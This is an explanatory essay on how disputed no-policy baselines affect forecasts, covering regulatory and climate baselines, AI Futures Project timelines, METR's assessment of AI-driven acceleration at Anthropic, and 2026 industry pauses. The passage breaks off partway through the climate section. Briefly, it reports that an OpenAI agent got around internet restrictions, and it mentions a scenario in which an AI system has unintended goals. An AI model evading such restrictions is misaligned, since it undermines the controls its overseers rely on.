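# Reporting AI forecasts when the no-policy baseline is disputed

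## What a counterfactual baseline is and why it changes a forecast

A counterfactual baseline is the path an analyst assumes the world would follow without some policy. For example, anyone who claims that a law prevents a certain number of accidents is comparing the accidents under the law with those they assume would happen without it. Technology forecasts depend on a similar assumption whenever governments or companies could hold the technology back. For AI, the relevant policies include the safeguards companies build into their systems, laws that bind those companies, and deliberate slowdowns of development.

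Suppose two forecasters, Mara and Joel, agree that AI systems able to do all of a company's software engineering would arrive in 2029 if nobody held development back, and in 2033 if governments imposed a slowdown. They also agree that there is a 50% chance of a slowdown. Mara publishes 2029 because she sees her job as forecasting the technology. Joel averages over the two possibilities and publishes 2031. A reader comparing the dates would think the forecasters disagree by two years, although they agree on both scenarios and how likely each is. Members of a single team can also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly forecasts AI milestones, found that its own members did, and announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

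### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, all things considered, usually with a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, similarly describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve (IPCC, 2018).

A projection is weaker than a forecast. It is what a model or a group of experts concludes would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. *Annex I* (2022), the IPCC's glossary, notes that those assumptions "may or may not be realised". For example, an economist who projects a deficit under present tax law is not predicting whether the law will survive the next election. A scenario is the described set of assumptions itself, and it may or may not come with a probability.

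It is easy to turn a projection into a forecast by accident. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". A journalist who writes "will" where the modeller wrote "would" has made that change without any new calculation.

Mara's date is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a named condition holds. Joel's is unconditional, so it averages over everything that might happen, including policy changes. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster makes a best estimate of everything except the condition, whereas a modeller making a projection may fix a dozen inputs by assumption.

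Probabilities make the relation exact. Write M for "the milestone arrives by 2030" and S for "governments impose a slowdown". Then

P(M) = P(M | no S) × P(no S) + P(M | S) × P(S)

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 48%, and she could honestly publish either 60% or 48%. A colleague who gives the milestone a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, but thinks a slowdown is 44% likely, also has an unconditional forecast of 48%. Readers who see only the 48% can't tell that the two disagree about both the technology and the likelihood of a slowdown. The gap between her 60% and her 20% is also not necessarily the effect of a slowdown, because the worlds in which governments impose one probably differ in other ways too.

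### Three baselines and one ambiguous label

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) tells its economists to use as the baseline their best assessment of "the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". They then describe the world with the regulation in force and measure the difference between the two. Three ways of describing the world without the policy are common in this field.

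- A no-policy baseline leaves out all relevant measures taken after a chosen date.
- An existing-measures baseline includes the measures already adopted and nothing further.
- An additional-measures scenario adds planned or proposed measures to the adopted ones. It usually serves as the policy case, though it can become the baseline for some still later proposal.

Countries' climate reports use nearly the same three scenarios, called "without measures", "with existing measures" and "with additional measures" (Wartmann, Sheldon and Watterson, 2021, *Projections of Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Removals*).

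"Business as usual" does not belong on the list, because people have used it to mean two different things. Wartmann and colleagues take it to mean no climate policy beyond what already exists, which is an existing-measures baseline, and the 2022 IPCC glossary defines it the same way. Yet Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2020), in *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis*, point out that researchers have often treated no-policy baselines as equivalent to business as usual. An older IPCC definition describes baseline scenarios as including mitigation measures already in force or planned, but also gives "no policy scenario" as an interchangeable name. When an AI forecast refers to "business as usual", readers should therefore check whether the baseline includes today's safeguards.

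Definitions also differ on how far a baseline should be treated as a prediction. EPA wants likely outcomes and no outlier scenarios, so its baseline is close to a conditional forecast. The older IPCC definition describes baselines as "counterfactual constructions" that are not intended to predict the future. Both approaches are workable, but only a baseline like EPA's gives a reader grounds to say "this is where we are heading otherwise".

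### The same 55 incidents, counted several ways

In this invented example, a country expects 100 serious AI incidents in 2030 if nobody takes measures against them. The measures its parliament has already adopted lower that number to 70, and a proposed rule would lower it further, to 55.

The minister who sponsors the rule can truthfully claim that it avoids 15 incidents a year, because 70 are forecast without it and 55 with it. Using the same forecast of 55, the head of the government can truthfully say that all the government's measures together avoid 45. Attributing all 45 to the rule is a mistake that triples its claimed benefit, even though nobody has changed their beliefs about AI.

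Now suppose the opposition is about to win an election and has promised to repeal the adopted measures. If the new rule would prevent the repeal, then without the rule the country would return to 100 incidents, and the rule by itself would avoid 45. But this depends on a political forecast that the repeal would happen without the rule and that the rule would stop it.

If the repeal goes ahead regardless, the rule alone will not bring incidents down to 55, because they start from 100. The rule previously cut incidents from 70 to 55, a little over a fifth. If it cuts 100 by the same proportion, the country will have about 79 incidents.

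| Comparison | Without | With | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures against none | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| The rule, if adopted measures stay anyway | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| The rule, if it prevents their repeal | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| The rule, if their repeal happens anyway | 100 | about 79 | about 21 |

The last row makes it hard to divide credit between the rule and the other measures. In the order in which parliament actually acts, the other measures avoid 30 incidents and the rule avoids 15. If parliament had passed the rule first, the rule would have avoided about 21 and the other measures about 24. The total is 45 either way, but each share depends on which the analyst applies first, and the incident figures don't establish a correct order.

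A comparison with the present would mislead for a different reason. Suppose the country has only 40 incidents a year today because few of the systems are in use yet. With the rule, it would have 55 in 2030, which is 15 more than today but 15 fewer than it would have that year without the rule. EPA insists on comparing outcomes with and without a rule because the economy and much else would have changed in any case.

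### The choices that fix a baseline

The 100 and the 70 depend mainly on five choices: the cut-off date, which measures count as adopted, whether those measures are enforced and extended, what other actors do, and how the technology develops on its own. Most of these are familiar in US regulation. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research centre at George Washington University, compared the 2003 version of the federal instructions for regulatory analysis with a 2023 draft revision. Both versions told agencies to consider changes in the market, outside factors, other regulations and the degree of compliance.

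The cut-off date matters even for a baseline called "no policy". Wartmann and colleagues describe a world in which nobody takes climate measures or ever has. For Grant and colleagues, a no-policy baseline includes the effects of past policies on technology up to a base year and assumes no policy after it. For AI, safety tests that companies adopted in 2024 would fall outside a no-policy baseline that starts in 2023 but inside one that starts in 2025. If a forecast states its cut-off date, readers can work out which measures the baseline includes. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives April 2025 as the cut-off for the content of its AI scenarios.

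Deciding which policies count as adopted can be difficult. EPA includes finalised regulations in the baseline, along with regulations that are certain to come, for example because a court has ordered them. If another unfinished rule would fundamentally change the result, analysts may need to do the analysis both with and without it. Careful analysts could easily disagree about whether to include AI companies' voluntary promises, because these affect behaviour now but no law keeps them in place.

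The analyst then has to decide whether the adopted measures will work as written. EPA's economists commonly assume full compliance with existing rules, even where they know compliance is incomplete, and may test that assumption separately. In the example, if incomplete compliance meant that the adopted measures prevented only half the incidents they should, the country would have 85 incidents without a new rule. A new rule with proper inspections that cut the total to 55 would then prevent 30 incidents, but an analyst who had assumed full compliance would credit it with only 15. Similarly, if a proposal extends a programme that is about to lapse, the baseline may have to include the lapse, or the extension will appear to have no effect.

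A policy's effect can depend entirely on what other actors do. In 2019 EPA repealed a 2015 rule that defined which waters fall under federal protection. Nobody knew how many states would go on applying the 2015 standard. The repeal would change little in states that did, but would reduce both costs and benefits in the rest. EPA used several baselines to show the range of possible effects. An analyst of a national AI law has to make similar guesses about what foreign governments and rival developers would do.

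Technology also changes with or without the policy. The IPCC, following the OECD, lists "autonomous" gains in energy efficiency among the assumptions behind a baseline. Grant and colleagues add that one country's subsidies can make solar panels cheaper in another country that has no climate policy, and that a modeller who misses this will overstate the second country's baseline emissions. Without any law, the AI incident count could fall because customers who want reliable products get developers to fix some faults, or rise because wider use creates more chances for something to go wrong. EPA warns against assuming a great deal of innovation in one sector and ignoring it in others. By the same reasoning, a baseline in which AI capabilities advance quickly while commercial work on reliability makes no progress needs to be justified.

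People with a stake in the answer can make any of these five choices. Grant and colleagues note that some governments have set climate targets relative to a no-policy baseline and have indicated they might later revise it. A government that promises to keep emissions 30% below a baseline of 100 units can emit 70. If it raises the baseline to 120, it can emit 84 and still keep the same promise.

### Why nobody can check a counterfactual directly

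In 2030, the country in the example can count its incidents, but it cannot observe how many there would have been if parliament had rejected the rule. Suppose the count is 55. A supporter says it would have been 70 without the rule, while a sceptic says 58, because the companies were fixing the problem anyway. The count is consistent with both claims. IPCC (2014) gives this as the reason it is hard in practice to establish that a climate project has cut emissions beyond what would have happened anyway, and Grant and colleagues call the no-policy baseline "inherently unknowable".

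An analyst can get indirect evidence by comparing the firms a regulation covered with similar firms it did not cover, if any exist. Several years of data from before and after the change help, as do statistical controls for other changes over the same period. EPA recommends these methods but still finds it challenging to separate a rule's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. It also reports that such retrospective studies of its own rules are relatively rare. These methods seem harder to apply to AI policy than to most other areas, because a law that binds every large developer at once leaves few comparable firms outside it.

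Conditional forecasts have a version of the same weakness. If governments impose a slowdown, nobody will find out whether Mara's 2029 was right, while Joel's unconditional forecast can still be scored. Mara's date is more informative about the technology, but it is harder to hold her to it. She can make it easier to check by defining her condition in advance. Otherwise, she could use a pause of a few weeks at one company to excuse a missed date.

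### Layered disclosure

Layered disclosure means publishing figures for the same outcome under several stated policy assumptions. In the example, the government would print 100, 70 and 55 together and state which measures each figure includes and as of what date, so that readers could calculate the differences themselves.

Agencies have used more than one baseline before. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the US Department of Transportation compared every version of a proposed rule with three baselines, two of them built around another rule it was proposing at about the same time. Grant and colleagues think it can be justified to show a current-policy scenario beside a no-policy baseline, because nobody knows how long current policies will last. They also give an example of what a second comparison adds. If one route to a climate target needs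 £20 billion more investment than another, the difference seems large on its own but small when both routes need £200 billion more than current policy.

EPA, by contrast, considers one well-defined baseline enough in most cases and warns that additional baselines make it easier to compare the wrong things. The worry is reasonable. Suppose that the proposed rule costs £30 million a year and avoids 15 incidents against the existing-measures baseline, which is £2 million per incident. Someone who instead divides that cost by the 45 incidents avoided in the no-policy comparison gets about £670,000 per incident, but this figure counts the benefits of all the measures and the cost of only one. EPA recommends keeping the baselines few, naming the one in use whenever a result appears, and never combining results from different ones.

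Even well-labelled layers don't show which one the authors expect. A reader planning for 2030 needs a probability for each layer, or an unconditional forecast alongside them. The layers also tend to come from one model. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI use will spread, the 100, the 70 and the 55 will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

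## AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project now forecasts the way Mara does, but its members took more than a year to settle on this approach, so their earlier dates are harder to interpret.

### How the project came to state its condition

The project's best-known work, *AI 2027* (April 2025), is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest system has goals they did not intend, and the story splits into one ending where the company races on and another where it slows down. Automated coding arrives months before the split, so its date is the same in both endings. Anyone who quoted that date was quoting one that assumes no slowdown, even if they thought the slowdown ending was more likely.

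In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Readers had no good way to tell whether the mid-2028 date already allowed for governments slowing progress, as the AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026. Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasters adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Since then, their forecasts have been "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible".

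The reason they give is short. They think such a forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Their simplest model helps to explain the appeal. Let u be the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's medians in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

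5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028.

This calculation leaves out government action. Suppose a slowdown begins after a year and stretches the doubling time to ten months. The first year covers 2.4 of the 4.25 doublings needed, the rest take about 18 months, and the date moves to early 2029. But to get that date, a forecaster has to guess when the slowdown starts, how strict it is and which companies go along with it, and surveys of programmers' productivity don't help with those guesses.

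The project studies slowdowns in a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published before the August update. The project team links to that scenario when calling for an international agreement on AI development. Research for Plan A also led the team to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, which lets them predict what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. Plan A is therefore an additional-measures scenario, or close to one, and its dates don't belong in the same series as the project's timelines.

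### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

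They estimated the new dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Using staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also reran the analysis with their existing model, keeping only the simulation runs in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as they now believe it is. The median date in those runs is February 2027, but it is later if the runs must also match a lower speedup in May 2026.

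The spread from February 2027 to mid-2028 gives some indication of technical uncertainty, though much of the evidence comes from a single company and the methods could easily share the same errors. The spread does not account for uncertainty about policy. Each method extrapolates from a trend or a model, so a serious slowdown could put the real date outside the whole range, and that would not show that any of the extrapolations was bad.

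### Anthropic's progress with and without AI help

The biggest reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main conclusions at length. METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's internal capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues quote a more specific guess of "perhaps ≈80%".

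The doubling and the 80% rest on different comparisons. The doubling compares Anthropic with its own past, which METR could at least measure. Even so, the result depends on the period chosen, and METR lists Anthropic's unusually low early growth among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher than Anthropic's past rate, the same recent progress would be a 1.6-fold acceleration.

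The 80% compares Anthropic in October 2026 with a hypothetical Anthropic that reached the same month without help from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of the pace on a ratio scale, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else multiplies it by about 1.15. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7 for AI's contribution, which roughly implies that Anthropic without AI would now be progressing about 15% faster than it used to. Applying the same 80% to METR's low and high figures gives AI contributions of about 1.2 and 2.4, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about the 80% itself.

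What would Anthropic have done without AI? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how much hangs on the answer. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to keep up. Progress doubles. Now remove the AI but leave the extra compute in place. Progress is still 1.37 times its old rate, so AI gets the credit for a factor of only 1.46. But perhaps the company would never have bought that compute if AI had not given its researchers more experiments to run. In that case both disappear together, and AI gets the credit for the whole doubling.

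Tadepalli counts compute for experiments as a separate cause of the acceleration and concludes that AI's share falls below 50%. On a ratio scale, that would put AI's contribution to a doubling below about 1.4, compared with 1.7 in the November forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out a role for experiment compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. The forecast's 80% share for AI looks like the weakest number in this calculation, since counting experiment compute separately is enough to bring it below 50%.

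An experiment would be better than accounting, but it is getting hard to find people willing to work without AI for comparison. METR (2026) ran a trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR concluded that the data were an unreliable signal.

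Self-reports give much larger estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold increase in labour alone would almost quadruple the pace of progress, which is more than METR's high figure. Either these staff overestimate their productivity gains or they are not typical of the company. Each of them also had to imagine doing the job without AI, so the survey relies on many unobserved baselines instead of one.

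Outsiders can't check how METR weighed all this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He was more cautious than the forecasters about AI's contribution, writing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

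### Objections to the no-slowdown date itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that these forecasts are too fast even if nobody deliberately slows AI development. He uses OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their own researchers give to AI. The systems complete tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. By this measure, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times too long.

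Naam grants that exponential growth could soon close a hundredfold gap, which is only about seven doublings. His more damaging claim is that between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict.

Part of Naam's argument does not apply to the newer forecasts. In August the AI Futures Project was already giving most weight to coding uplift, partly because nobody knows what task length an Automated Coder would need. METR was also told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that handles only short tasks could still save them a great deal of time. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without people, so slow growth on real tasks suggests that milestone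 is further away. Naam's figures therefore seem to be stronger evidence against a 2027 arrival than against METR's estimate of the present pace.

METR studied the automation of AI research, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but dispute that this would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because data from outside AI research may be slow to collect. METR's findings don't address that dispute, so they support the 2027 date for a superhuman researcher better than they support the 35–65% figure for white-collar work.

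Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues call that outcome "likely". He adds that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit progress. It is unclear whether his estimate already includes some chance of that. If it does, his view of the technology may be closer to theirs than the two estimates suggest.

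### What other timelines assume

Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts from the public, asks when particular AI systems will be publicly announced. On 26 July 2026, it showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The questions set no condition about policy, so a forecaster who expects a treaty to delay the announcement should give a later date. Nobody can tell how many forecasters consider treaties.

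*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its LEAP expert panel, reports a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), given that it arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that it will is 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The condition excludes scenarios in which AGI doesn't arrive this century, but it still allows for governments delaying AGI by 20 years.

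| Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None about policy |
| LEAP experts | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

The forecasts in the first and last rows are 23 years apart, but they use different milestones and conditions, so the gap shouldn't be read as disagreement about the speed of AI research. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and LEAP ran its survey in April and May, months before METR's report. The conditions probably explain a small part of the gap, but no one can work out how small without the missing slowdown probabilities.

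The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on OECD scenarios for 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios describe how the technology develops, and policy is only one possible cause of each. Progress might slow because developers run short of data or because governments restrict computing power. Readers who want to use the slower scenarios as evidence about regulation need to know what causes the slowdown.

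### Whether 2026 met the condition

The assumption of no deliberate slowdown matters because companies held back some of their own work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported in September that the company had paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training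 environments for several weeks.

Under the August wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", 2026 did not meet the condition. It may have met the November wording, which excludes only a "substantial" slowdown without specifying how long or widespread that would have to be. It is also unclear whether the August wording excludes delays from ordinary safety work, such as a month spent testing a model before using it. If it does, the forecast is closer to a no-policy baseline than to an existing-measures one.

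These pauses probably moved the dates only a little. METR's assessment overlapped with several of them, running from mid-August to late October, and METR still found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during the same weeks. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

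Shelving a release also affects some forecasts more than others. Metaculus forecasters are predicting a public announcement, which a company can postpone by keeping a model to itself. The project's superhuman AI researcher milestone doesn't require an announcement, because its definition depends on what the company would choose to do with its own staff. OpenAI could therefore reach that milestone on time even if it deliberately missed a Metaculus date.

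A larger slowdown is possible but contested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. OpenAI has since published figures on how its models' text prediction has improved over time and proposed using them as a measure for pacing. If other companies did the same, forecasters could define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as six months in which the measure improves at less than half its previous rate.

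### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

In the earlier example, the milestone had a 60% chance of being reached without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, so a 30% chance of a slowdown gave an unconditional forecast of 48%. A 10% chance of a slowdown would give 56%, and a 50% chance would give 40%. The forecast falls below 50% once a slowdown is more than 25% likely, so two people who agree about the technology can disagree about whether the milestone is likely because they expect different policies.

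The same calculation works for the November forecast of white-collar automation, using invented numbers for the slowdown. Suppose a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance of arrival before 2028 to 10%. The published range of 35–65% then becomes about 28–49%, which puts even the most confident author's estimate below 50%.

Multiplying a forecast that assumes no slowdown by the chance of no slowdown can overstate the unconditional probability. Governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so AI is disproportionately on a slow path in the cases where no slowdown occurs. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which reaches the milestone by 2028 if nobody interferes, or a slow path, which doesn't. Governments impose a slowdown in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, and it always prevents the milestone. The overall chance of a slowdown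 is 30%. A forecaster who asks what would happen if nobody interfered gets 50%. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of no slowdown gives 35%, but the true unconditional probability is 25%, because governments impose no slowdown in only half of the fast cases, which are themselves half of all cases.

"As fast as is technically feasible" sounds like a statement about what the technology allows, as the forecaster's 50% is. To convert it into a forecast of what will happen, a reader needs the probability of a slowdown in the worlds where the technology moves quickly, not just the overall probability of a slowdown.

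### One number or both

There is a reasonable case for publishing only the conditional number. People who study AI research have some expertise in how fast it can go, and much less in what Congress or the Chinese government will do. A number that combined the two would rely less on what they know. Lifland and colleagues also want their forecast to persuade companies to pause, so to publish an unconditional date they would have to estimate how persuasive they would be.

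The assumption of no deliberate slowdown tends to get lost. The November post is titled *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, with no mention of a slowdown. Twelve days later Tadepalli, a careful reader who disagrees with the forecast on technical grounds, summarised it as "superintelligence in 2027", also without the condition. Even a rough unconditional forecast would be more useful to a hospital or ministry planning for 2028 than that summary.

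The authors could also blame a missed date on the pauses, as Mara could, because they haven't defined "substantial". If they also gave an unconditional forecast, they couldn't use the pauses to excuse a miss in that one.

On balance, the project should publish both forecasts. It can still put the conditional one first, because that is the one its authors know most about. The most useful addition would be the probability of reaching the same milestones by the same dates if a specified slowdown happens, which the project currently leaves out. Readers may well judge the politics better than AI forecasters do, but they need that probability to combine their own view of how likely a slowdown is with the project's forecast.

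## How countries report emissions with and without climate measures

The AI Futures Project publishes its dates under a single policy assumption. Countries in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, have an official format for publishing projections under several assumptions. They submit a "biennial transparency report" every two years, in which developed countries must project their greenhouse-gas emissions. The format has three projections, which correspond to the 100, 70 and 55 incidents in the earlier example, but only the middle one is compulsory.

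### What the rules require

The rules are in the annex to decision 18/CMA.1, published by UNFCCC, the UN's climate change secretariat. A footnote defines the three layers.

| Layer | Policies and measures it includes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| With measures | Those "currently implemented and adopted" | Compulsory |
| With additional measures | Implemented, adopted and planned | Optional |
| Without measures | None implemented, adopted or planned after a chosen starting year | Optional |

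Countries report emissions projections "with measures", "with additional measures" and "without measures", which match the existing-measures baseline, the additional-measures scenario and the no-policy baseline. A "without measures" projection rarely describes a world without any climate policy, because it leaves out only the measures taken after a starting year that each country chooses. An official who followed the guide by Wartmann and colleagues, which also leaves out earlier measures, would probably get a higher baseline and a larger effect for the country's policies.

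Developing countries that lack the capacity to report projections are encouraged, but not required, to do so. If they do, they can use a less detailed method and stop at the end date of their current climate pledge. All other countries must project at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five, so a report from 2024 runs to 2040 or later. Countries must break the figures down by sector and by gas, give totals with and without land use and forestry, and show the projections next to their past emissions.

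Under the decision, countries "shall" report a with-measures projection but only "should" report the information needed to check it. That information includes the models, the expected growth of the economy and population, the policies assumed in each projection, any changes of method since the last report, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes with different inputs. The standard tables include one for assumptions such as population, GDP and energy prices, according to a presentation for the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement. Countries must also list their main policies and, as far as possible, label each one planned, adopted or implemented. But a country can meet the binding requirements for projections without stating which of those policies its with-measures figure includes. This seems a serious gap, because without that list nobody outside the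 ministry can tell what the baseline is.

The decision also bars anyone from using the projections to judge whether a country is keeping its pledge, unless the country has named a projection as the baseline for that pledge.

### One power sector in three layers

Wartmann and colleagues explain that all the models rest on one multiplication: the amount of an activity times the emissions per unit of it. Take an invented country that uses 80 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year and emits 0.6 million tonnes of CO₂ per TWh, or 48 million tonnes in total. Its economists expect demand to reach 100 TWh by 2030 if nobody intervenes. An efficiency standard from 2008 will lower that by 10%. A law from 2020 that closes coal plants will reduce emissions to 0.5 million tonnes per TWh, and planned wind farms would reduce them further, to 0.4. In millions of tonnes, the three layers for 2030 are

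- without measures: 100 × 0.6 = 60
- with measures: 90 × 0.5 = 45
- with additional measures: 90 × 0.4 = 36

The government can claim that its adopted measures avoid 15 million tonnes a year and that its planned ones would avoid 9 million more. Emissions with the adopted measures are only 3 million tonnes below today's 48 million, because demand grows in the meantime.

Several defensible choices would change those claims, as the following table shows.

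| Choice | Without | With | With additional | Credit to adopted | Credit to planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, starting year 2005 | 60 | 45 | 36 | 15 | 9 |
| Coal law counts only as planned | 60 | 54 | 36 | 6 | 18 |
| Starting year 2015 | 54 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Parliament repeals the efficiency standard | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The second row depends on what "adopted" means, which the paragraphs on projections leave open. In a discussion in Canada's Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca, a speaker said that measures in the with-measures case must be "funded, legislated and implemented" and attributed this test to UNFCCC. The decision is looser, because it doesn't mention funding and it includes measures that a government has adopted but not yet implemented. If the coal law has passed but has no budget, the speaker's test moves it to the additional-measures layer. The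 government's total claim is still 24 million tonnes, but planned measures now account for three quarters of it. There is a good case for the stricter test, since an unfunded law may well achieve nothing, but it causes problems when a reader compares a country that uses it with one that doesn't. Someone building an existing-measures baseline for AI would have to make the same choice about a safety law whose regulator has no staff yet.

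If the without-measures path starts in 2015, as in the third row, the government gets no credit for the 2008 efficiency standard. The rules allow a government to pick an early year to look effective, or a later one to show what it has done since the last election.

Repeals change the with-measures layer. Countries "should" identify measures that have ended since their last report and explain why. In the example, repealing the efficiency standard also increases the savings credited to the wind farms, because electricity use is higher and there are more emissions for them to cut. The definitions don't cover a repeal that a government has announced but not yet passed. It could arguably count as a planned policy, and then the "additional measures" layer might have higher emissions than the with-measures layer.

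Adding up the separate effects of measures is risky because the measures can overlap. The efficiency standard alone would save 6 million tonnes, and the coal law alone would save 10 million. Together they save 15 million, not 16 million, because the standard removes some of the electricity that the coal law would have made cleaner. With dozens of measures, the error could be large. The decision allows countries to explain how their measures interact but doesn't require it.

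In its 2025 synthesis of the first round of reports, the UNFCCC counted 4,816 policies and measures, 2,122 of them with an estimated emission reduction. The estimates for 2030 cover 1,345 measures from 46 countries and blocs and total 7.2 billion tonnes. The UNFCCC warns against reading this total as a reduction from today's level, because many estimates compare 2030 with market conditions from decades earlier. The total may also count some reductions twice. For 272 measures, countries avoided this by including the estimate in another measure's.

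The example also shows why a sensitivity analysis is useful. If demand reaches 120 TWh instead of 100, the without-measures and with-measures figures rise to 72 and 54 million tonnes. The adopted measures then avoid 18 million tonnes, so they look more successful, even though the country will emit more than it does today.

### What the first reports add up to

The same subtraction works on real totals, up to a point. UNFCCC combined the 2030 projections of the European Union and 29 other countries, which together produced about 32% of the world's emissions in 2020. Leaving out land use and forestry, it found:

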